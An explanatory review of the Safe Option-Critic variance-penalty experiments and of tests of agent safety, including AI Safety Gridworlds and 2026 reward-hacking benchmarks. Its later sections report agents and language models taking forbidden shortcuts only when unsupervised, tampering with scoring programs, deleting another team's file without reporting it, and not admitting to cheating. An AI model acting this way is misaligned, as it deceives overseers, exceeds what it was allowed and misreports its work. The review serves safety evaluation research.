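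The ice does not harm the agent, and about half of the agent's steps there earn a bonus. Relabeling the ice as a lottery would leave the rewards, routes and graphs unchanged, but few people would call an agent safer for avoiding a lottery. To test whether variance is a good measure of safety, an experimenter would need hazards for which variance might give the wrong ranking, such as the noisy cell and the rare disaster in the earlier three-cell example.

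The 2021 version also plots the sum of absolute TD errors, which varied less between trials when the penalty was used. The sum is again close to the quantity the method penalises, so this result adds little evidence about safety.

When Jain and colleagues varied only ψ, a weight of 0.1 gave a clearly smaller spread in returns and, more surprisingly, the highest average return. Avoiding the ice cannot raise the best achievable average, since crossing it doesn't lower the return on average and a detour only delays the goal. The higher average more likely comes from faster learning, because fewer random rewards disturb the agent's value estimates, as Gehring and Precup found in their own slippery grid.

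### Different step sizes

The main comparison changes more than the penalty. Jain and colleagues tuned the ordinary and the safe agent separately and ended up with different step sizes:

| Test | Part of the agent | Ordinary | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, both versions | Critic | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| | Intra-option policies | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | Termination functions | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Puddle world, 2021 | Critic | 0.1 | 0.5 |
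| | Intra-option policies | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| | Termination functions | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Tuning each method separately is a fair way to compare their best performance, but then it is hard to tell whether the penalty kept the agent off the ice, because a large critic step size could produce some of that effect by itself.

In the earlier corridor example, stepping onto the ice has a value of 49.5 and turning back has a value of 46.6. Suppose an agent without any penalty has learned both values correctly and then gets a bad reward on the ice. With a step size of 0.5, any reward below −5.8 lowers its estimate for the ice to less than 46.6, which happens on about 35 per cent of crossings if the reward's standard deviation is 15. With a step size of 0.1, the reward would have to be below −29, which happens on fewer than 3 per cent of crossings. An agent that turns away after a bad reward rarely returns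 to correct its estimate, so it looks cautious when it is only overreacting to its latest experience.

The runs that varied only ψ are better evidence, and they suggest that the penalty reduces the spread of returns. They don't include a count of visits to the ice. A map for an agent with ψ = 0 and the same step sizes as the safe agent would show how much of the avoidance comes from the penalty.

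### A puddle the agent can walk around for free

Puddle world tests whether the method still works when the agent cannot store a separate value for every position. The agent moves in a square with sides of length 1, in steps of 0.05 up, down, left or right, plus a little random drift. Reaching the goal in the top right corner earns a reward of 50. A puddle with sides of 0.4 is in the centre, and every step from inside it gives a normally distributed reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 8. The agent learns with overlapping coarse grids, so nearby positions share value estimates. It has two options and up to 5,000 steps per episode.

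With ψ = 0.015, returns over 50 trials again varied less than with ordinary option-critic. Jain and colleagues mapped the agents' visits during one episode, averaged over the 50 trials. The safe agents entered the puddle less often, and their sample routes went around it.

This result shows that the penalty can work with shared value estimates, but not what an agent would give up for safety, because avoiding this puddle adds no moves. Ignoring the drift, a trip from the bottom left corner to the goal takes 38 moves whether the agent goes through the middle or along the edges, since it cannot move diagonally. From every starting point outside the puddle, at least one of the shortest routes goes around it. A risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer that route to an equally short one through the puddle, so even a very small penalty can be enough to make an agent go around.

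The detour may reduce return only slightly in the four rooms as well. Ordinary agents used both hallways about equally, which suggests that the two routes are about equally long from many cells. Neither test places a hazard on a much shorter route, where an experimenter could measure how much return the agent gives up as ψ rises.

### CartPole, where safety and score are the same thing

In the 2018 CartPole test, the agent had four options and received the usual 1 point per step. Jain and colleagues tried several values of the penalty weight ψ over 50 trials each. The best, 0.25, led to faster learning and less varied returns than no penalty. They list a single step size, 0.1, for every part of the agent, so step size appears less likely to confound this comparison than the others. But picking the best of several weights by their results favours the safe agent somewhat, since the ordinary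 agent has only one weight, zero.

They suggest that the penalty helps the agent avoid actions that might topple the pole. It's hard to see how, because the reward never varies and the physics involves no chance, so the environment has almost no randomness for the penalty to pick up. The TD errors must come largely from three other sources.

One source is learning, since the value estimates take time to settle. Another is the coarse description of the state. The agent's features divide position, velocity and pole angle into three ranges each and angular velocity into six. If the angle ranges evenly split the 24 degrees within which the pole counts as upright, a pole leaning 5 degrees and one leaning 11 degrees fall into the same range. The first may be easy to save while the second is about to fall, but the agent can give them the same value. The resulting errors look like randomness, although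 a finer description would remove them. The third source is the agent's random choice of actions and options.

As derived, the penalty covers only the first push of an episode, when the pole is nearly upright and neither push is dangerous. The largest errors come at the end of the episode, when the pole falls. The penalty may still steady learning, because the features for an upright pole recur often, but that would make it an aid to learning rather than a safety mechanism.

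Even a clear improvement would be ambiguous, because CartPole has no measure of safety apart from the score. The only accident is letting the pole fall, and the score is the number of steps before that happens. An agent that trains for 100,000 steps drops the pole about 2,000 times if its episodes last 50 steps on average, and about 1,000 times if they last 100. Anything that improves learning therefore also appears to improve safety. The smaller spread has a similar explanation, since the score has a maximum of 200 and agents that always reach it have no spread. The CartPole tests of robust options at least varied the length of the pole, so they tested something besides learning speed.

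An experimenter could measure safety separately from score by adding a rule, such as a speed limit for the cart, and counting violations. The city-grid tests of option shielding did this with traffic rules.

### Tests with a hidden score

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind had already published nine gridworld environments in which safety and reward can conflict. In each one, the agent sees the reward and learns from it, while a hidden "performance function" measures what the designer wants, including safe behaviour. DeepMind (2017) described the environments as part of a shift towards empirical testing in a field whose technical research had been mostly theoretical.

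In these grids, the agent usually gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. In the "absent supervisor" environment, a short route to the goal crosses a punishment tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. If it is, the agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile. If not, the visible reward is unaffected, but the hidden score still drops by 30. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reports that the detour scores 41 on both measures. Without a supervisor, the shortcut earns a visible reward of 47 but a hidden score of 17.

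The "lava world" environment tests whether an agent copes with a changed map. The agent learns to cross a bridge over a lake of lava, and in the test the bridge is one cell further up or down. The visible and hidden scores are the same in this environment.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep learning agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. On the changed lava map, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. The researchers trained each agent with 20 seeds but removed the worst quarter of the runs to reduce variance, which is an odd choice for a safety test because the worst runs may matter most.

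Neither version of Safe Option-Critic includes tests in these environments, and a variance penalty would probably not help in either. The agent can see when the supervisor is absent, so it can learn that the tile then carries no penalty, and the shortcut has no variance. Moves in lava world always succeed, so once the agent rarely explores, walking along the edge of the lava is as predictable as walking far from it. Leike and colleagues suggest that an agent could pass by keeping as far from the lava as possible, but a variance penalty would not encourage this on the training map.

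Leike and colleagues respond to the objection that it's unfair to judge an agent by a score it cannot see. They argue that real designers also leave things out of the reward, and that they want agents to follow an objective in spirit rather than to the letter. A weakness of the hidden score is that it combines safety with success. An agent that stands still in the absent-supervisor grid for all 100 steps loses 100 points, so it scores far below one that takes the forbidden shortcut. Reporting violations and completed tasks separately would avoid this.

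### The same grids in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the suite, and in 2025 Kushwaha and colleagues listed it among the benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. But most of its maps are fixed, so an agent can memorise a safe route. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024), a working paper revised in November 2025, extends the code with random layouts, different maps for training and testing, and multiple agents and objectives. In one environment, the agent collects food among dangerous tiles, with separate scores for food and injuries. According to Pihlakas, the original suite arguably oversimplifies by leaving out such competing objectives.

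Opryshko, Jain (a different Jain) and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, used the absent-supervisor grid to test a defence against misleading rewards. When an experience brings a reward the agent didn't expect, the agent simulates further training with and without that experience. It rates the two resulting policies by its current estimates and discards the experience if training on it gives the lower-rated policy. Over ten seeds, the ordinary learner exploited the visible reward, while the protected agent did about as well as one trained directly on the hidden score.

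The protected agent had a head start. It first practised in a version of the grid where the supervisor was always present, so it had already learned that the tile was bad. The designer has to know which loophole to remove in order to build such a practice version.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the grids to language models as text maps, without explaining the goal or the rewards. They also trained small models on the visible reward. The first three rows of the table below are averages calculated from Gallego's route scores, with a supervisor in half of the episodes. The other rows are Çağatan and Zhao's results.

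| Absent supervisor | Visible score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the detour | 41 | 41 |
| Takes the shortcut only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |
| Always takes the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
| GPT-5-mini, untrained on the task | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, untrained on the task | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on the visible reward | about 40 | about 25 |

The two scores themselves are more informative than the gap between them, which is 15 points both for an agent that always takes the shortcut and for one that takes it only when unsupervised. Çağatan and Zhao treat the gap as a sign of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. The two untrained models score a little below an agent that always takes the shortcut, and Çağatan and Zhao confirm that these models preferred the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present. This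 may be ignorance rather than cheating, since the prompt did not explain the tile or the supervisor. The trained model's scores, from a run that had not finished, look more like those of an agent that behaves well only under supervision.

Çağatan and Zhao tested how much not being told the goal affects a model's performance in a boat race, another of the original grids. The boat earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and can collect them by moving back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without being told. The missing instructions therefore explain much, but not all, of the first model's failure.

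Gallego let language models write and revise their own rules between attempts. After an unsafe step, the model received a warning that didn't explain what was wrong. In the absent-supervisor grid, Gemini 3 Flash learned to take the detour in all three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent, with a median hidden score of 25 and a range of 17 to 41, although the paper's text reports 41 for both models. In the boat race, Claude already went the right way without any feedback and scored 20. When it revised its rules using only the visible reward, its median hidden score fell to −10.

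Gallego evaluated the models in the same grid where they had received warnings based on the hidden score. Leike and colleagues had asked experimenters not to give feedback in the evaluation environment, because they wanted solutions that carry over to new situations. Gallego's results show that a model can learn from warnings about a particular hazard, but not that it would avoid a similar hazard elsewhere without warnings.

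A hidden score can also be high by accident. In the off-switch grid, the agent's route crosses a tile that stops it half of the time, and pressing a button disables the tile. The designer wants the agent to leave the button alone, so the hidden score ignores episodes in which the tile stopped the agent. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, close to the maximum, but its written reasoning wrongly described the tile as an object to collect and being stopped there as picking the object up.

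## What do the Atari results show?

The Atari experiments are the largest test of Safe Option-Critic, and the only one in which the agent learns with a deep neural network. With the best penalty weight ψ for each game, its average score was higher than the ordinary agent's in all three games, but it scored lower in half of the combinations of game and weight. Like the CartPole experiments, the Atari experiments do not measure safety separately from the score.

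### Three games and five weights

The games come from the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a set of Atari 2600 games that researchers use to test learning agents. In Ms. Pacman, the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts flee for a while, and the player can then eat them for bonus points. In Amidar, the player paints rectangles by walking along their edges while avoiding enemies. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour.

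Jain and colleagues added the penalty to A2OC, the deep-network version of option-critic, to make Safe-A2OC. Each agent had four options and a deliberation cost of 0.02, and reportedly trained for 80 million frames. The true figure may be 320 million, because the 80 million limit in the original A2OC training script, *train.py*, is measured in agent moves, each lasting four frames.

The table shows average scores over 100 games after training, with standard deviations in brackets. The first row is ordinary A2OC.

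| ψ | Ms. Pacman | Amidar | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
| 0.15 | 2,056 (468) | 781 (169) | 1,478 (962) |
| 0.25 | 2,290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

The best weight raises the average score by 19 per cent in Ms. Pacman, 22 per cent in Amidar and 5 per cent in Q*bert. The standard deviation falls by 21 per cent in Ms. Pacman and 45 per cent in Q*bert, but rises slightly in Amidar. The lowest scores probably improve in all three. If scores were normally distributed, the average of the lowest 5 per cent would rise from about 725 to 1,475 in Ms. Pacman, from 340 to 490 in Amidar and from 4,300 to 10,700 in Q*bert.

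However, no single weight above zero beats the ordinary agent in every game. A weight of 0.05 gives the best result in Q*bert but lowers the Amidar score by a quarter and increases the spread in Ms. Pacman. A weight of 0.10 is best in the other two games but lowers the Q*bert score by 14 per cent. Jain and colleagues appear to have chosen the weight for each game from the same scores that they report. As in the CartPole test, this tends to exaggerate the gain. Testing newly trained agents at the chosen weights would give a fairer estimate.

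They also tuned ε, the probability that the agent picks its next option at random rather than the one with the highest value. It was 0.2 for every weight except 0.05, where they list "0.2/0.3" without saying which game used which value. Part of the difference between the results for 0.05 and the other weights may therefore come from ε.

The standard deviation is lower than the ordinary agent's in nine of the twelve combinations, but often because the score is lower too. In Q*bert, the agent with ψ = 0.25 has the smallest spread of the five, but it averages 298 points, about what a player earns for changing the colour of twelve cubes. Judging safety by spread alone would therefore rank this agent first, even though it can barely play.

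### Why might a larger weight ruin Q*bert?

Between ψ = 0.10 and 0.15, the average score in Q*bert drops by 90 per cent. Jain and colleagues attribute poor results at high weights to agents that are too risk-averse and explore too little. The released program, *OC_theano.py*, suggests a more specific explanation. As written, it changes the probability of each action in proportion to

$$\delta - \psi\,\delta^2$$

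where δ is how much better the outcome was than the agent had estimated. If δ is negative, both terms make the action less likely. If δ is positive, the penalty works against the ordinary update, and once δ exceeds 1/ψ it outweighs it. The agent then becomes less likely to repeat an action that went very well.

This limit is 20 at ψ = 0.05, 10 at 0.10, about 6.7 at 0.15 and 4 at 0.25. Because the program clips each reward to at most 1, a limit of 6.7 corresponds to roughly seven more rewards than expected. A Q*bert player earns a reward for each cube that changes colour, so a good run early in training could plausibly exceed the limit. An agent that learned to avoid such runs would score very low.

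Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. The penalty's side effect on the value estimates, described earlier, could also contribute. Either way, a low score at a high weight doesn't necessarily mean the agent is too cautious about danger.

### One hundred test games or five hundred?

The 2018 and 2021 versions of *Safe Option-Critic* report identical scores and standard deviations but describe them differently. The 2018 version describes the scores as averages over 100 games and does not mention how many agents played them. The 2021 version describes them as averages over five seeds, with each seed's run averaged over 100 games.

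Both descriptions could be correct if the earlier one left out the number of runs. The instructions for the released code, *safe a2oc delib*, cover training an agent, watching it play and averaging learning curves over several runs, but they include no command for playing 100 test games, so they do not settle the question. One example refers to a folder named "models_run5" and uses the same five weights as the table, which fits the account of five training runs, at least for the learning curves.

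The Q*bert averages more likely come from 100 games per weight than from 500. Q*bert awards points in multiples of 25, so an average over 100 games must be a multiple of 0.25, while an average over 500 games only has to be a multiple of 0.05. The exact averages are 16,881.25, 17,642, 14,490, 1,477.5 and 298.25, all multiples of 0.25. With 500 games per weight, the chance of this happening would be about one in 3,000. The 100 games could still be 20 from each of five agents.

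How much the gains mean depends on the number of agents. If one agent played all 100 games at each weight, the gain in Q*bert is about 1.1 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate), so it could easily be luck. The gains in Ms. Pacman and Amidar would be 4.4 and 5.6 standard errors, too large to be explained by a lucky set of test games. But they would show only that one trained agent played better than another, and a second training run could reverse the order. If the numbers in brackets instead describe how much the average scores of five agents differed, the gains would be only about 1.0 standard errors in Ms. Pacman, 1.3 in Amidar and 0.2 in Q*bert.

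The descriptions of the learning curves changed between versions. In 2018, Jain and colleagues reported that agents with a suitable weight learned better than the ordinary agent in all three games. The 2021 curves, which average five runs per game, show a clear advantage only in Amidar. The 2021 text describes the improvement in Ms. Pacman as marginal and the two agents as about equal in Q*bert.

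Jain and colleagues infer that the penalty can improve play after training even where it hardly affects the learning curve. Another possibility is that the table reflects fewer training runs than the curves do. The results would be hard to reproduce exactly because the original A2OC script picks a new random seed each time and has no setting for choosing one.

### Comparison with agents that have no options

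Both versions of Safe Option-Critic also compare their scores with published results for four agents that choose single actions. These are DQN, two later improvements on it, and A3C, which A2OC extends with options.

| Agent | Ms. Pacman | Amidar | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 764 | 133 | 4,590 |
| Double DQN | 1,241 | 169 | 11,021 |
| Dueling | 2,251 | 173 | 14,176 |
| A3C | 851 | 284 | 21,308 |
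| A2OC, no penalty | 2,285 | 761 | 16,881 |
| Safe-A2OC, best ψ | 2,711 | 925 | 17,642 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that options with the penalty outperform single actions in two of the three games. Ordinary A2OC, which uses options without the penalty, also outscores all four single-action agents in those two games, so the penalty does not change the number of games in which options win.

The comparison is also uneven because the agents played under different rules. All twelve scores for agents without options appear in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced A3C, and come from a test called "human starts". Each game in that test begins from a position that a human player reached, and the agent plays for up to 30 minutes. The A2OC script begins each game at its normal start, after a short delay, and allows 20 minutes. If the Safe-A2OC tests also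 used the normal start, their agents began in the positions they had seen most often in training.

DQN's average score in Amidar was about 740 in its original 2015 evaluation, which used normal starts, compared with 133 from human starts. Ordinary A2OC scored 761, so the apparent advantage of options over DQN in this game nearly disappears when the normal-start DQN score is used.

The methods also differ in how their settings were chosen. The A3C row reports the best of three variants for each game, which favours A3C. The Amidar score comes from a network trained for one day, and the scores for the other two games come from a network with memory. On the other hand, *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* tuned the learning rate and similar settings on six games and then fixed them for all 57, while Jain and colleagues chose ψ separately for each game.

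The fairest comparison is between Safe-A2OC and ordinary A2OC, which share code and most settings, but even this baseline is uncertain. An earlier A2OC agent, with the same deliberation cost but somewhat different settings, scored 880 in Amidar without any penalty. The best Safe-A2OC score, 925, is only 5 per cent higher.

None of these comparisons shows whether the penalty needs options to work, because Jain and colleagues did not test an Atari agent with the penalty but no options. They also don't report how long the options lasted, but their settings strongly favour long ones. In the released program, an option becomes more likely to stop only if it is worse than a fresh choice by more than 1.01, which is slightly more than the largest reward the agent can receive for a move.

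### What varies in a deterministic game?

Jain and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the penalty making the agent aware of "intrinsic variability" in the rewards. But the Atari emulator is deterministic, so an agent that starts from the same position and makes the same moves at the same times gets the same game. An agent can therefore do well by memorising a sequence of moves that would fail if anything changed.

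Jain and colleagues cite 2017 work by Machado, Bellemare and colleagues on evaluating Atari agents, which recommended adding randomness by having the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Farama Foundation, which maintains ALE, offers the games in two forms. "NoFrameskip-v4" never repeats an action at random, and "v5" does so with probability 0.25. The A2OC script uses "NoFrameskip-v4". If Safe-A2OC kept this setting, its test games did not have the kind of randomness that Machado and colleagues recommended.

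The games could still differ for two reasons. First, the script waits four to seven moves before the agent takes over, though the wait is four moves in about two-thirds of games. It waits again after each lost life. Second, the agent draws each action from the running option's probabilities, stops options at random, and picks one in five new options at random. Most of the spread across 100 games must therefore come from the agent's own behaviour and the way the game magnifies small differences. An agent could reduce this spread by choosing less randomly, without avoiding anything dangerous.

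The game can look random to an agent that is still learning, because it sees only the last four frames and not the full state of the emulator. Two positions that look identical may lead to different outcomes. Caution can be sensible in such positions, but the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge. The 2021 version of *Safe Option-Critic* classifies the method as one for randomness in the environment, and these games contain almost none under the A2OC script's settings.

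Reward clipping is another problem for the explanation. Jain and colleagues point to power pellets in Ms. Pacman, which let the player earn a bonus for eating ghosts. After clipping, eating a ghost earns no more reward than eating an ordinary pellet.

Losing a life can affect the penalty, however. By default, the script ends the learning episode when a life is lost, and the agent expects no further reward. Suppose the agent values its position at 10 and a ghost catches it on the next move. The TD error is then −10, and with ψ = 0.1 the penalty term is also −10, so the update discourages that move twice as strongly as ordinary A2OC would. The agent could therefore learn from the penalty to avoid sudden deaths, even though this effect depends little on the variation in points.

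Randomly repeating actions would make the test more informative about caution. In Ms. Pacman, an agent that turns away from a ghost at the last moment is safe if the emulator always executes the chosen action. If the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead, the agent may turn too late, so keeping further away becomes worthwhile.

Researchers can still choose Atari environments with or without random action repeats. Version 0.11 of ALE cut the number of registered environments from 960 to 210, but the Farama Foundation kept the form without random repeats because it is the most popular, and the form with them because it follows recommended practice. The foundation warns that repeated actions can lower an agent's performance, so a fair comparison has to use the same setting throughout.

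### Does the cautious agent live longer?

The most direct evidence about safety comes from videos and sequences of images. Jain and colleagues report that the Ms. Pacman agent trained with the penalty escapes from ghosts and survives longer. In the one game they show from each agent, the ordinary agent eats one power pellet and some other pellets before losing its first life, while the agent trained with the penalty eats all four power pellets and many ordinary ones.

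This behaviour fits the explanation based on sudden deaths, because ghosts cannot hurt the player for a while after it eats a power pellet. It fits less well with the idea that the agent avoids variable rewards, since the large, variable bonuses depend on power pellets. But eating them is also a good way to score points, so an agent that had simply learned the game better would probably do the same.

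For Amidar, Jain and colleagues show the final images of three randomly chosen games per agent. The agent with the penalty has painted more rectangles. The images mostly reflect its higher score and don't show how often enemies caught it. Completing a rectangle can also make the enemies harmless for a short time, so progress and protection are hard to separate in this game too.

One game per agent is too little evidence for a claim about survival. Jain and colleagues do not report how long the agents lived on average or how often they died, and do not count a lost life as a rule violation. They suggest a more formal analysis of the agents' behaviour as future work.

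Counting deaths per game would reveal little, because a game normally ends only when the player has no lives left. Two agents can lose the same number of lives even if one survives twice as long. The average number of moves per life would be a better measure, and it would have been easy to record because the training script already detects every lost life.

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues define 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games, separately from the score, and report that the best available agents violated most of them. These agents had learned to score well, so their failures are a reason not to treat a high score as evidence of safety. The researchers also built a shield that uses the emulator to explore possible outcomes a limited number of steps ahead. It needs access to the emulator but not to the agent's inner workings, so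 in principle it could be added to an agent with options.

The *bounded prescience* code can label the standard Atari environments with safety information for other agents. One of its properties for Amidar is that the player should not lose a life. A tester could apply this property to A2OC with and without the penalty and compare how long each agent plays before violating it.

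## How far can small tests support a safety claim?

Suppose a cautious agent completes 100 test episodes in a gridworld without entering a forbidden cell. To conclude that the agent is safe, a designer has to assume that its true failure rate is close to zero, that entering the cell is a good measure of harm, and that the agent would behave similarly in a larger environment. Running more episodes can support only the assumption about the failure rate.

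### What a clean record rules out

If an agent fails in each episode with probability p, independently of all other episodes, the probability of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record still allows at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

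By the statistical rule of three, an agent that completes 100 test episodes without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 3 per cent. At any higher rate, it would have less than a one in 20 chance of completing all 100 without failing.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean episodes needed | Time on a robot, at one minute per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
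| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years |

A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million episodes to support the claim in the last row. A very good agent can fail the stricter test, which allows no failures in 3 million episodes, by bad luck. If its true failure rate is one in 10 million, a tenth of the permitted rate, it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in those episodes.

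The tests of options are much smaller than this. Jain and colleagues mapped the routes of their four-room agents over 80 test trials. Even if no agent had touched the ice in those trials, the true rate of contact could have been as high as 3.7 per cent. De Cooman and Suykens saw no crashes in ten training runs of their motorway agent, which is compatible with a crash in up to 26 per cent of such runs.

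The rule also assumes that the test episodes resemble the conditions the agent will meet later. If an agent always makes the same moves in a deterministic game, 3 million episodes from one starting position contain no more information than a single episode.

### One agent or a method of training agents?

A thousand failure-free episodes from one trained agent tell us much more about that agent than about the method that produced it, because another seed may lead to a different policy. Suppose a method produces an agent that never crashes nine times in ten, and otherwise one that crashes in half of its episodes. Across all the agents it produces, 5 per cent of episodes end in a crash. But a researcher who trains one agent has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no crashes, however long the test. If they saw none in 1,000 episodes and applied the rule of three, they would wrongly put the method's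 crash rate below 0.3 per cent.

If one training run in ten produces an unsafe agent, a study with five seeds has a 59 per cent chance of producing only safe agents. It needs 29 seeds for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one unsafe agent. A company that plans to use one particular agent can test that agent thoroughly and ignore the rest, but it has to repeat the tests whenever it retrains.

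*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) showed how unreliable comparisons based on a few runs can be. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues collected 100 training runs per game for several Atari agents and found that conclusions drawn from average scores alone often changed under a fuller statistical analysis. They recommend reporting an uncertainty range with every result and summarising performance with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs, ranked by score.

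The interquartile mean is useful for comparing typical performance, but it can hide a safety problem. Suppose eight trained agents score −500, 90, 90, 91, 92, 93, 94 and 95, where −500 means the robot fell down the stairs. The ordinary mean is 18.1 and the interquartile mean is 91.5. If the first agent had scored 90 instead, the interquartile mean would be the same. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which plot the share of runs above each possible score. These suit safety better because the failed run remains visible at the low end.

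*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, separates uncertainty about the average from variation between agents. It discusses tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that a given share of runs will fall into. A simple version uses the worst run as the lower limit. With 29 runs, a researcher can be 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of newly trained agents would do no worse than the worst run. With five runs, the number often used in papers on deep reinforcement learning, that share falls to 55 per cent at the same level of confidence.

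### Looking for failures instead of waiting for them

A tester can also use fewer episodes by choosing situations where the agent is likely to fail. Suppose one episode in 10,000 begins beside a ledge, and the agent falls in half of those episodes. Its failure rate is one in 20,000, so a test with 1,000 ordinary episodes has a 95 per cent chance of including no falls.

If the tester instead starts half of the 1,000 episodes beside the ledge, the agent falls about 250 times. That doesn't mean its failure rate in normal use is 25 per cent, because the tester has made the dangerous start 5,000 times more common. Dividing each fall by 5,000 corrects for this and gives 250 / 5,000 / 1,000, or one in 20,000. In general, if P(x) is the normal probability of a situation x, Q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) the probability of failure there, then

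$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[f(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x)\right]$$

This works only if the tester knows roughly which situations are likely to cause failures, which is hard to learn when the agent rarely fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) solved this by learning from weaker versions of the same agent. An agent fails far more often early in training, and the tester can use those failures to train a network to predict which situations are dangerous. The tester then concentrates on those situations when evaluating the finished agent.

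In tests on simulated driving and a simulated humanoid, their method found failures and estimated failure rates many times faster than random testing, in minutes or hours instead of days. For some agents, random testing missed the failures even when it used as much computation as training.

The method relies on the finished agent failing in roughly the same situations as earlier versions did. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the predictor may direct the search away from it. The formula above remains correct as long as the test includes every situation in which the agent can fail, but the test can still miss failures in situations that rarely come up. A search that finds a crash therefore establishes more than one that finds nothing.

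For an agent with options, an obvious place to search for failures is in the states where it switches from one option to another. Random episodes may rarely include the one switch that goes wrong, such as one made when a car reaches a corner at full speed.

### Is an erratic agent a dangerous one?

Running more episodes cannot show that a test measures the right thing. The 2018 version of *Safe Option-Critic* argues for building a notion of safety into hierarchical agents because applications where mistakes are serious need it and because it helps people understand an agent's decisions. The paper defines safety as controllability, so it treats unpredictable outcomes as a sign of danger.

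A good argument for this choice is that an agent can calculate TD errors in any task. Unlike a shield or a cost limit, a variance penalty can therefore make the agent cautious about hazards that nobody listed. A robot that often gets unexpected results on a particular floor probably has less control there, so it is sensible for it to stay away until someone finds out why.

But as the three-cell example showed, variance does not reflect harm that happens every time, that the reward ignores, or that the agent has not yet encountered. So although risk aversion is a reasonable extra precaution, lower variance is weak evidence that an agent has become safer.

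Two simple experiments would help show whether a measure tracks safety. The tester can add a known hazard and check that the measure gets worse, then change something harmless and check that the measure stays the same. Variance would fail the second check in the four rooms, where the ice does no harm on average.

A measure can also go wrong by tracking ability, as the CartPole score does. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in language models, whose scores on many safety benchmarks rose closely with their general ability and the computing power used to train them. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. The benchmarks can still be useful, because more capable systems can also make fewer dangerous mistakes, but a higher score is hard to credit to a safety method.

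### Agents that cheat reliably

Tests of today's AI agents often count a kind of failure that reward variance cannot define. The security company Gray Swan began publishing such results in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each of the 20 models is scored by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

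Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that the company repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

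| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with openly available weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A variance penalty would not help. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 when a program accepts its work and 0 otherwise. An honest attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while cheating by tampering with the program always works. Honest work then has an average reward of 0.6 and a variance of 0.24, and cheating has an average of 1 and a variance of 0. Subtracting the variance from the average increases the advantage of cheating from 0.4 to 0.64. CVaR at 5 per cent increases it to 1, because the value is 0 for honest work and 1 for cheating. Under either measure, a risk-averse agent has a stronger incentive to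 cheat than a risk-neutral one.

An explicit rule against tampering could work better, but somebody still has to define and detect cheating. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

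The statistical limits of small tests apply here too. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. Even a model with no cheating in 140 such runs could cheat about 2 per cent of the time. The difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of models with similar scores is less certain.

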